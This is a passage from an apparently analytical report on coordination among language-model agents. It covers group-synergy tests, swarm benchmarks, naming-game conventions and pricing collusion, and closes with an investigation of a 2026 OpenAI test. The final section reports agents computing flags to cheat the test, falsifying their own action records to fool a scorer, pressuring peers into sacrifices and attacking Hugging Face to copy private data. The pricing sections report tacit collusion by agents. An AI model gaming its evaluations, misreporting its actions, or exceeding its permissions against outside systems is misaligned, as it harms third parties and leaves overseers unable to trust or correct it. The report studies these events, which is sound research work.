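On the first measure, only about 3.5% of groups individually beat the shuffled data at the 5% threshold, fewer than expected by chance. Pooled tests were still highly significant, both across all groups and within each condition. This measure therefore provides evidence of a tendency across many groups, but would be little help in judging a single swarm.

The measure based on pairs was significant in more groups (37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas and 18% with the added instruction). But three agents' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error only with the added instruction. The third agent added almost nothing to the best pair's prediction, so Riedl attributes this result to agents lining up with the group's overall behaviour, not to complex three-way coordination. Stable differences between agents were more common with personas than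 without, and most common with the added instruction.

The choice of null model could reverse the conclusion. In one check, Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two. When Riedl removed simple trends over time from the data, the plain and persona groups showed significant synergy between pairs, but the groups with the added instruction did not (p = 0.99). When Riedl instead removed what the simulated halving agents would have done, only the groups with the added instruction showed significant synergy (p = 0.025).

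Riedl considers the second comparison the stricter test and attributes the earlier failure to sparse data. The second comparison suits the question better, because the feedback works like the broadcast in the first example. But a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence when a study runs this many tests. A useful rerun would give each group the feedback that a different group with the same target had received. The agents could then no longer affect one another, so any remaining synergy would have to come from their separate responses to the feedback.

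#### Results for other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The last column of the table gives the share of groups whose agents differed significantly from one another, with the conditions in the same order.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, personas | Success, added instruction | Groups with distinct agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% |
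| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% |

The evidence of synergy was strongest for Qwen3 and mixed for the others. Gemini groups, for example, passed some versions of the first measure and failed others. With the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, most groups had distinct agents, but groups rarely solved the task because they kept swinging from too high to too low.

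Qwen3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it often got stuck in a loop. An agent would work out that 8 was too low and 9 too high, look for a whole number between them, reread the instructions and start again. Its reasoning sometimes included the possibility that the other agents' guesses were changing, but did not settle on a response. Riedl reduced the problem by telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once, so the Qwen3 results come from a slightly different prompt.

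#### Intention, usefulness and the prompt

A positive result on these measures doesn't show that the agents intended to coordinate. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated thought from synergy, which also occurs in very simple systems. Some agents wrote about the others, and one hoped that if its "compañeros" were clever, "they'll flank me with 8 and 10". But the prompt had told the agents to consider what others might guess.

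It also doesn't show that the coordination was useful. GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often in all three conditions. With three of the four other models, groups given the added instruction did worse than groups given personas alone. Riedl found that synergy was associated with success when the agents also shared a good deal of information, but neither was enough alone. The estimated benefit of the added instruction through synergy narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Riedl doesn't claim that a group beats a single agent, which would require the equal-budget comparison described earlier.

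Finally, a positive result is not evidence that the behaviour is independent of the prompt. The clearest alignment came when agents were instructed to complement the group, so it counts as prompted behaviour in the terms used here. The result is still useful because someone building a swarm may be able to produce the same pattern deliberately.

### Coordination without a leader in SwarmBench

In most demonstrations, agents can read everything their colleagues write. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, wanted to know what happens when language-model agents work under restrictions more like those of ants or birds. Their benchmark, SwarmBench, puts the agents on a grid with no leader. Each sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it, remembers about five rounds, and can send anonymous messages of up to 120 characters to agents within view. (Gao, Jin and colleagues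 (2026) use the name *SwarmBench* for an unrelated test of how well an orchestrator manages subagents.)

There are five tasks, each lasting up to 100 rounds:

- In Pursuit, agents score a point each time they surround a prey that moves faster than they do.
- In Synchronisation, all agents must switch their lights on, then all off, and so on, with a point for each change.
- In Foraging, they carry food to a nest and score a point per delivery.
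- In Flocking, they arrange themselves into a given shape and score for getting closer to it.
- In Transport, at least five agents must push a heavy block out of an exit and then escape, with more points for escaping early.

Ruan and colleagues tested thirteen models, all of them now old, with five runs per task. These are the average scores of five of them:

| Model | Pursuit | Synchronisation | Foraging | Flocking | Transport |
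|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |

No model was good at everything, and scores varied a lot between runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's high score in Synchronisation has a standard deviation of 9.6, so some runs must have gone far better than others. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored at all in Transport. For both, the standard deviation is exactly twice the average, which is what one successful run and four zeros would produce.

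A group of 16 agents did better than a group of 8 at pushing a simpler block, but larger groups did worse at Foraging, probably because the agents got in each other's way. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes crowded together so tightly that they blocked the route to the food or the nest.

In one published example from Transport, the agents' messages were ineffective, but a reader who saw only the messages would think the group was well organised. Agents exchanged precise coordinates, and one announced that a five-agent push was "confirmed" and under way. Another said in four of five consecutive rounds that it was moving to the same square. By the last of these rounds it still had not arrived, and in its own analysis it placed a different agent there.

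#### Did the messages matter?

Ruan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each agent's next action from what the agent saw and the messages it received. In several tasks the messages were the better predictor. But the group's score was only weakly related to the contents of messages, and more strongly related to physical behaviour, such as how far agents moved and how often they pushed together. The researchers conclude that agents coordinated mainly by watching each other and their surroundings.

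That summary oversimplifies their data. In Pursuit, the feature most closely correlated with the score was the proportion of digits in messages, which may reflect shared coordinates. In Synchronisation, it was average message length. Neither correlation proves that the messages helped, since a more capable model might both write more detailed messages and play better.

The ablation by Zou and colleagues is more informative because it used tasks from SwarmBench. Without messages, 16 agents scored almost nothing in Synchronisation but did slightly better in Pursuit. This fits the tasks, since agents can surround prey if each one simply moves towards it, but an agent that sees only its immediate neighbours has no easy way to know when everyone's light is on. The scores can't be compared directly with those of Ruan and colleagues because the agents and group sizes differ.

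Zou and colleagues also show that leaderless agents can do much better with training. They trained a single model, Waggle, on examples of what an agent should do and tell its neighbours in a given situation, then used that model to run every agent in a group. Groups of 16 Waggle agents scored 5.8 in Synchronisation, compared with 3.4 for agents exchanging ordinary messages. When 64 agents combined data, Waggle agents succeeded 58.2% of the time with about eight messages each, while agents exchanging ordinary messages succeeded 14.3% of the time with nine.

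No one assigned roles, and Zou and colleagues describe the resulting organisation as emerging from repeated local decisions. But the model had learned when to share information and when to abandon a plan, so in this report's terms much of the coordination was trained. A simple hand-written rule also did surprisingly well, succeeding at combining data 77.6% of the time with 16 agents, slightly more often than ordinary messages did.

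### When each agent knows something different

Agents can surround prey without telling each other anything, but some tasks are impossible unless they share information. The data task in the ablation comes from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 such problems. The simplest involve finding something like the largest number in the whole data set, and the hardest include sorting all of it. The agents decide for themselves what to share and with whom.

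Across 1,620 experiments with three open models, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time and the worst 8.2%. Liu and colleagues also gave a single agent all the data for comparison. Pairs running GPT-OSS-120B lost 15% to 49% of that agent's success rate, depending on task difficulty, and groups of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the two harder levels.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents usually gather enough information but fail to put it together. Their main evidence is that partial scores were much higher than success rates. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial score of 88% and a success rate of 62%. However, the partial score gives credit for answers that are close to correct, and an agent could get close without having all the data. A more direct test would be to check the logs for whether each agent received all the data it needed.

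#### The hidden-profile test

Psychologists have long studied a version of this problem in human groups and call it a hidden profile. Suppose four people are choosing between two houses. All four know that the first has a garden, a new kitchen and a short commute, but only one knows that its foundations are sinking. The facts they share favour the wrong house, and the group will choose correctly only if that person speaks up and the others listen. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026), groups in this situation spend much more time on facts that everyone knows than on facts that only some members know, and they choose correctly less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

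Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the options and then voted. The right option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups running Mythos 5, and 17–36% of the time in groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the difficulty was in bringing the facts together, not in judging them.

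If each of four agents voted by tossing a coin, at least three would choose correctly in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. The weaker models' groups did about as well as that at best. With 400 episodes, the margin of error is less than five percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between those groups and Mythos 5.

The agents may have influenced one another despite the poor results. An agent that knows the decisive fact and still votes with the others may have been influenced too much. There is no private vote from before the discussion to compare with the final one. If nearly all agents started with the wrong option, even a group success rate of 36% would suggest that some changed their minds for good reasons. The discussion did harm if the agents with the decisive facts started with the right option and then abandoned it.

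The transcripts could also show whether an agent failed to share a fact or the others gave it too little weight. Anthropic notes that people in human groups may never mention facts that only they know, or may not press them once a consensus has formed, but it doesn't report how often each happened among its agents. An experimenter could test which failure occurred by having the harness post the decisive fact at the start of the discussion. If the group then chose correctly, the agent that knew the fact had probably not shared it originally, or had shared it too late. If the group still chose wrongly, the other agents had read the fact and given it too little weight.

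*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) provides 65 hidden-profile tasks that others could use to try this. Five of the tasks are adapted from experiments with people.

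## Separate agreement from shared training

Agents that run on the same model can agree without influencing each other. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how likely it is to give each possible reply to a prompt. Copies of the model given the same prompt therefore have the same most likely answer, and their replies differ only because the software picks each reply at random according to those probabilities.

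Anthropic found several examples of agents making the same choice. In an early version of its game-building test, 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop, agents had no guidance on what to write about, yet several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to create something impressive, over half the agents built ray tracers, which draw images by simulating light, or compilers that can compile themselves.

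The story title is the clearest case, because agents in different runs had no contact. The ray tracers and compilers are less clear, because those agents could talk to each other and some may have copied another agent's idea.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

Suppose each agent picks "mvp-game-loop" with probability 0.6, whatever the others do. Thirty agents would then produce 18 matches on average (30 × 0.6), and usually between 13 and 23. Anthropic's result is what you would expect if the agents had no contact.

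This calculation takes the 0.6 from the result it is supposed to explain, so it shows only that a shared favourite could account for the matches. A proper test would run 1,000 copies separately with the same prompt and starting files. If about 600 chose the name, a shared favourite would be enough to explain the matches. If only 100 did, 30 separate agents would average three matches and reach 18 about once in 40 billion attempts, so something in the swarm must have spread the name. Anthropic doesn't report such a test, but agents that all start at the same time have little opportunity to copy each other.

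Coordination would probably have produced fewer matches, since agents need different branch names to keep their work apart. Identical choices caused worse trouble when agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. When many agents make the same bad choice, the log can look like a planned attack even if they never agreed on one.

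### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents can settle on a shared name when every name is equally good. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025 and started a dispute about whether the agents were forming conventions or just repeating their training data.

In the main experiment, the software repeatedly paired two agents at random from a group of 24. Each picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five rounds and had instructions to maximise its points. The prompt described a two-player game, with no mention of a larger group. The software shuffled the list of letters for each agent every round, so agents could not agree just by picking the first one.

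Groups of agents settled on a single letter with each of the four models, and groups of 200 also did so in further tests with Llama 3. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A. Lone agents also overwhelmingly preferred A, so the groups could have agreed on it without negotiating. The ten-letter list left out A, and two of the models, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no significant favourite among its letters.

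The researchers then reduced the choice to Q and M. They also tested how many committed agents, which always used the other letter, were needed to overturn an established convention.

| Model | Lone agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
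| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call the groups' preference for M a collective bias because lone agents did not show it. The evidence is very strong for the Llama models but weak for Claude, where the split was 26 to 14. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The share of a group needed to overturn a convention ranges from zero to 67%, based on only three to ten runs per experiment.

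The bias appeared once agents had a history of past rounds. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match its partner both times, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, also failing both times, chose Q next only 45% of the time. These percentages would be equal if the model treated the letters the same way. The preference for M therefore came from the model, but it had no effect until agents met partners who chose a different letter.

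#### The objection that models recognise the game

One of the two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) is that the simulation's code cuts each agent's list of names down to the last one that matched, which makes further agreement almost automatic. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends this rule as a standard part of the game.

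The original experiments provide a better answer. The paper describes this pruning as part of the theoretical model, while the language-model agents receive a history of their last few rounds. When every Llama 3.1 agent remembered only Q, the group still switched to M without any committed agents, which would have been impossible if the code had left them with only Q.

The more serious objection is that the models' training data may have included descriptions of coordination games, and the models may be reproducing the expected result. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether they recognised the set-up, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a successful choice should be repeated. Fewer predicted that a whole group would converge, even though the question hinted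 at this by asking how the game would "converge globally". Barrie and Törnberg conclude that agents inventing a convention and agents reproducing published findings would generate the same data.

Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models did not recognise the whole experiment. When asked, every model's answers described a game against one opponent, not a population. The supposedly optimal strategy of sticking with the first successful name would also prevent a group from agreeing, because different pairs would stick with different names. Agents following a fixed script would not have given up a convention when a committed minority opposed it.

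The last argument rules out a fixed script but not a learned habit. An agent that usually keeps a name after a success and copies its partner after a failure would also switch when it met enough committed agents. Llama 3.1 agents in the two-letter game did almost exactly this, keeping a name after 99.4% of successes and changing it after 97.3% of failures. They could have learned that habit from descriptions of games or from ordinary human behaviour.

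Both sides are therefore right about part of the result. An agent can't work out which of ten arbitrary letters its group will adopt just from knowing how coordination games work, so contact between the agents must have helped to settle the choice. But the payoffs in the prompt gave the agents a reason to match, and training probably gave them the habit that let them do so. The convention is emergent only in a limited sense. Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) reach a similar conclusion. They accept the result as a norm under their own definition but note that it doesn't show which norms models would form for reasons of their own, because the experimenters set the payoffs.

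#### A test that changed its author's mind

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game with twelve small open models. Six of them reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the software could detect one. Records of the first twenty interactions survived for five of these models, and in them every pair already matched on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the models were retrieving a convention rather than forming one.

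But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the software counted any unreadable reply as the first name. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with random names. This revealed some real negotiation that the shared order had hidden. The same five models now took 75 to 129 interactions to agree, and another, Qwen2.5-7B, took 14 to 24 times longer than before and converged in only two of three runs.

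Most groups still settled on the same name as before, which suggests that the models were biased towards the name itself as well as its position in the list. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this flaw doesn't affect their result. But the flaw shows how an unnoticed detail of a prompt can make thirty agents appear to have already agreed.

### The pricing game

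Anthropic's pricing game, described earlier, is harder to interpret when the agents have no private channel. In the version with one, an agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and the price floors that followed were plainly coordination. The agents without a channel could only see each other's prices on a public board. Anthropic also calls the matching prices in that version collusion, but they have at least two other possible explanations.

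Copies of a model may share a default price. If they all know the wholesale price is 10, they may all consider 14.99 a sensible retail price. Another possibility is that each agent responds only to the prices on the board, for instance by matching the cheapest. The agents may also be colluding tacitly, which means they keep prices high without an agreement because each expects a price cut to start a price war.

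Equal prices can even be a sign of competition. Economists call this kind of contest a Bertrand game. In its simplest form, the goods are identical and customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition pushes every price down towards cost. Eight sellers all charging 10.01, just above cost, would be competing fiercely. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, therefore look for prices that both settle and stay above the competitive level. Anthropic doesn't report the price level, the number of runs or what isolated copies would charge.

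#### Why an agent might not undercut

Suppose four sellers with a cost of 10 all charge 15, and 100 customers divide equally among them. Each seller earns 25 × 5 = 125 per round. A seller that drops to 14.99 gets all the customers and earns 100 × 4.99 = 499.

If the others respond by cutting their prices to 10.01, and the first seller follows, each earns only 0.25 per round. Over four rounds, the seller that undercut makes 499.75, but would have made 500 by staying at 15. Undercutting is therefore a mistake if the price war will last more than about three rounds. An agent can work this out without sending a message, as long as it expects the others to retaliate.

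Other experiments make tacit collusion a plausible explanation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents could see each other's prices but couldn't communicate. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers tried, and one prompt produced profits close to a monopolist's. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to lower its prices for several periods, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts.

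Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war contributed to high prices by rewinding the simulations to early periods and replacing an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows that such a plan can raise prices, but not that it is usually the reason they are high, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war.

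Keppo and colleagues found that collusion depended heavily on what the sellers were told to value and how many there were. Two sellers based on DeepSeek-R1 charged about 22% more than the competitive price when told to plan for the long run, and roughly the competitive price when told to care only about immediate profit. The markup was 36% with three long-run sellers, 11% with four, and 3% with five. Anthropic used three to eight sellers, so the explanation for its smallest groups may not hold for its largest. However, the two studies used different models and markets.

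*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied agents selling identical goods. Agents that read the full history of rivals' prices and set one price each period could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and chose a range of prices only occasionally, moved towards the competitive level. A default price fixed in the model's weights would not explain that difference. But the two setups differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that seeing rivals' prices was the cause.

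#### Three reruns of the pricing game

Anthropic could tell the three explanations apart by changing its game and watching how the prices respond.

| Change | Shared default | Response to the board | Tacit collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide rivals' prices | Prices still match | Prices stop matching | Prices stop matching or fall |
| Have one scripted seller cut its price for a single round | Others don't react | Others follow it down and straight back up | Others stay low for several rounds before recovering |
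| Tell the agents it is the last round | No change | No change | Some agents undercut |

The second change needs care, because an agent that averages the last few prices on the board would also stay low for a while without intending to punish anyone. The third has a subtler problem, because an agent might undercut in the last round only because it remembers from textbooks that cooperation breaks down then. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, cooperation had the highest payoff in every round, including the last, but Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds.

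### Tests for shared defaults and recall

Isolated copies are the natural baseline for testing any claim that agents reached agreement together. Each copy should receive exactly what a member of the swarm receives, except contact with the others. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) ran a simple version of this check before interpreting a naming game on networks of 16 agents. It examined first choices across 2,000 independent prompts to see whether the model favoured any of the game's ten letters.

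First choices are not enough, as the preference for M showed, so testers should also give isolated copies some of the histories that swarm members would see. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) did this for every possible memory, measuring how likely a model was to choose each of two words. It then simulated groups of agents that followed those probabilities, and the simulations closely matched groups of real language-model agents.

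Agents in a group may influence each other even when a single agent's behaviour predicts the group's. Lone Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay" in their first choice, but simulated groups of six or more favoured "gay". A shared initial preference alone would have led the groups to favour "straight". The researchers could predict the reversal only by simulating the exchanges between agents.

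Repeated runs are useful but can mislead. If groups in the same conditions settle on different names, a single shared favourite cannot be the whole explanation. But agents may have influenced each other a great deal even when every run gives the same result. Flint and colleagues found that, above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word, because interaction steadily amplified small preferences. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

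**Invented symbols** remove familiar favourites such as the letter A. Flint Ashery and colleagues used random six-character strings, chosen so that lone agents had no clear preference, and groups still reached biased agreement. But Barrie and Törnberg argue that unfamiliar symbols are unlikely to stop a model from recognising the rules. They are probably right, because a matching game has the same rules whether the symbols are letters or random strings.

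Disguising a game's rules is a better way to deal with recognition, especially if the best action changes as well as the story. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of 100 points. A player who rejects the offer normally gets nothing, but in the altered version rejection earned 40 points, so a player should have refused anything lower. Only one of the twelve models did so consistently. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have earned it more. That is close to how people behave in the ordinary game. An agent that follows the published result when another action would earn more is probably relying on recall.

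It also helps to ask one agent to predict the outcome before the group starts. If it names the exact branch or price that the group later chooses, the agents may not have needed to interact to agree. If it predicts only that everyone will agree, its prior knowledge doesn't explain which option they chose. These answers still need to be checked against behaviour. Bin Tareaf asked models whether they recognised each experiment, and their answers did not predict how they played. A model can identify a game without using that information, or repeat a familiar pattern without being able to name it.

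**Mixed models** are a good test of whether a favourite is specific to one company's model. If agents from several companies all choose "mvp-game-loop", Anthropic's training alone doesn't explain the choice, although the companies' training data overlap. Mixed groups can also agree because one model dominates. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that the stronger model's convention took over in naming games with seven families of models. This is influence between agents, but it may not show much about how equals would negotiate. Among pricing agents, Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely reduced the markup, which was 21%, while pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm reduced it to between 2% and 8%.

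Agents can also run on the same model but start with different contexts, such as different backgrounds, lists in different orders or staggered starting times. Agreement that disappears when contexts vary may have depended on identical prompts, but the change could also have disrupted real coordination. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, one model stopped forming conventions when its persona was written as a table instead of a sentence. The safest comparison therefore gives the same varied contexts to isolated copies and to a connected group. If half the agents in each group build ray tracers or compilers, communication probably didn't cause the connected agents to choose those projects.

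## Judge coordination that nobody asked for: the OpenAI agents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI used tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. Within five days, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

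There is strong evidence that the OpenAI agents coordinated, even though OpenAI had tried to prevent contact between them and no prompt gave them roles or asked them to cooperate. This makes them the hardest case for anyone who expects every report of a swarm to prove unfounded. It is less clear how much of the coordination began on the message board, because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate and had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks.

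### What happened

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program and a known flaw in it. To prove that it broke in, the agent must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string called the flag. The agents had no direct internet access, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity.

Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas in the store. Other agents found the post and added ideas of their own. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

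According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents didn't just submit these flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. Much of the later activity on the board was an attempt to fool this scorer. Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, all apparently small tests. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer.

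OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems and then copied private data. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early the next morning, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### What the investigators had to work with

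Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact non-public information. They had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. To check for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action that posted 93 of them and a likely author for another six. This rules out the main problem with Moltbook, where a person could have typed any of the posts.

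Gaps in the evidence make the coordination harder to explain than to establish. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the investigators could not compare those agents with the tens of thousands that never found it. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not query because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

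The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. These analysts wrote over a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysts' summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents in the incident were. They also could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately deceived them, since the same model had taken part in the incident. Simple counts of messages are therefore more reliable than descriptions of the agents' motives.

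### Evidence that the agents worked together

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026) shortens this to one hour. Copies of one model facing the same obstacle may all look in the same place, so rapid growth doesn't prove influence. Some agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, and PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it.

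The agents' behavior after reading the posts is better evidence. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack at that point, and the share soon passed 90%. The agents had many different tasks, none of which called for attacking Hugging Face, so it is unlikely that hundreds would have switched to the attack within hours without reading the posts.

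A message could also stop an agent. One agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private data set to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The first agent then dropped the plan, a clear case of what Lowe and colleagues call positive listening.

#### Division of labour

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself on the board. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes. The new agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, most of them about ways to deceive the scorer.

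Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack. Recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

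Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as "a sprawling hierarchy". Agents did pass work down chains, but about nine in ten assignments came from agents other than the main coordinator, and different agents led different projects.

#### Conventions that spread

As the board filled up, agents had to search a huge list to find replies. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it. It announced the mailbox, but nobody posted there. About five hours later, another agent created a mailbox, apparently without knowing about the first, and others gradually began to use this one. About eight hours after that, an agent inspected a mailbox that another had just made, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made its own. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent over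 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

Agents invented the inbox twice, which suggests that the idea came from the model, whose training data must have included thousands of inboxes. But the agent that made its own inbox after inspecting another agent's was copying.

Agents also used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with shared work. One team allowed only a single agent to change a particular file. When the file disappeared and that agent didn't respond, a teammate looked at how the team had handled an earlier case. It then announced a countdown, heard no objection and uploaded a copy of the file. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

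#### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see how the scorer worked. Several agents left behind small programs that would report this to the board after their runs ended. An agent gained nothing from its own program, and a malfunction could have made the agent fail its task. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of success. Some agents recruited volunteers, looking for agents with little budget left and sometimes putting considerable pressure on them.

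The agents often reasoned that they had little to lose by these sacrifices. Many volunteers had already seen their flag and believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed the reporting programs deleted its own one minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. This is good evidence that agents would help others when they thought they had little to lose, and weaker evidence that they would do so when they expected to lose a lot. Some may have given up a lot by mistake, since the flags they thought worthless would have passed.

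#### Failures and conflicts

The agents often coordinated badly. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. Seven agents stopped running within five minutes, probably because several had crashed themselves while testing the same technique. Another agent then warned everyone to stop.

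After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

### Did the group achieve more than separate agents?

Separate agents could not have obtained the reports about the scorer, because each agent stopped running before there was anything to report. Wijk and colleagues think several other milestones were probably also out of reach for a lone agent, even one that ran for a long time. They add that it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. There is no baseline of independent agents to settle this.

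The group did poorly by its own goal. By 13 July it had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and it had spent days on a check that OpenAI wasn't running. Agents that run on the same model and have read the same paper may be bad at correcting a mistake they all make. The agents did coordinate, but this may have left many of them worse off than if they had submitted their flags on the first night.

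### Where the coordination came from

Nobody scripted the coordination, and the agents' original instructions did not prompt it. But once the agents reached the board, they read requests and assignments from other agents, and they may have treated these as instructions. Some of their apparent loyalty to the group could therefore be ordinary instruction-following.

#### The set-up gave agents a reason to look for help

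OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day as the independent one, states that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one: (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Impossible tasks probably made agents more likely to join the board, both by giving them a reason to look for another route and by keeping them running longer than agents that could solve their task and stop. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join. It had also switched off safeguards that its products use, and in later tests the production settings greatly reduced this kind of misconduct.

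Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board's members were not a fair sample of the agents in the test. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but we can infer little from that about what agents that never found the board would have done if someone had shown it to them.

#### Training made contact more likely

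OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate through an official tool, which lets an agent start a few subagents and exchange information with them. It believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases of agents using such channels even though the official tool was switched off. Training had then reinforced the behaviour.

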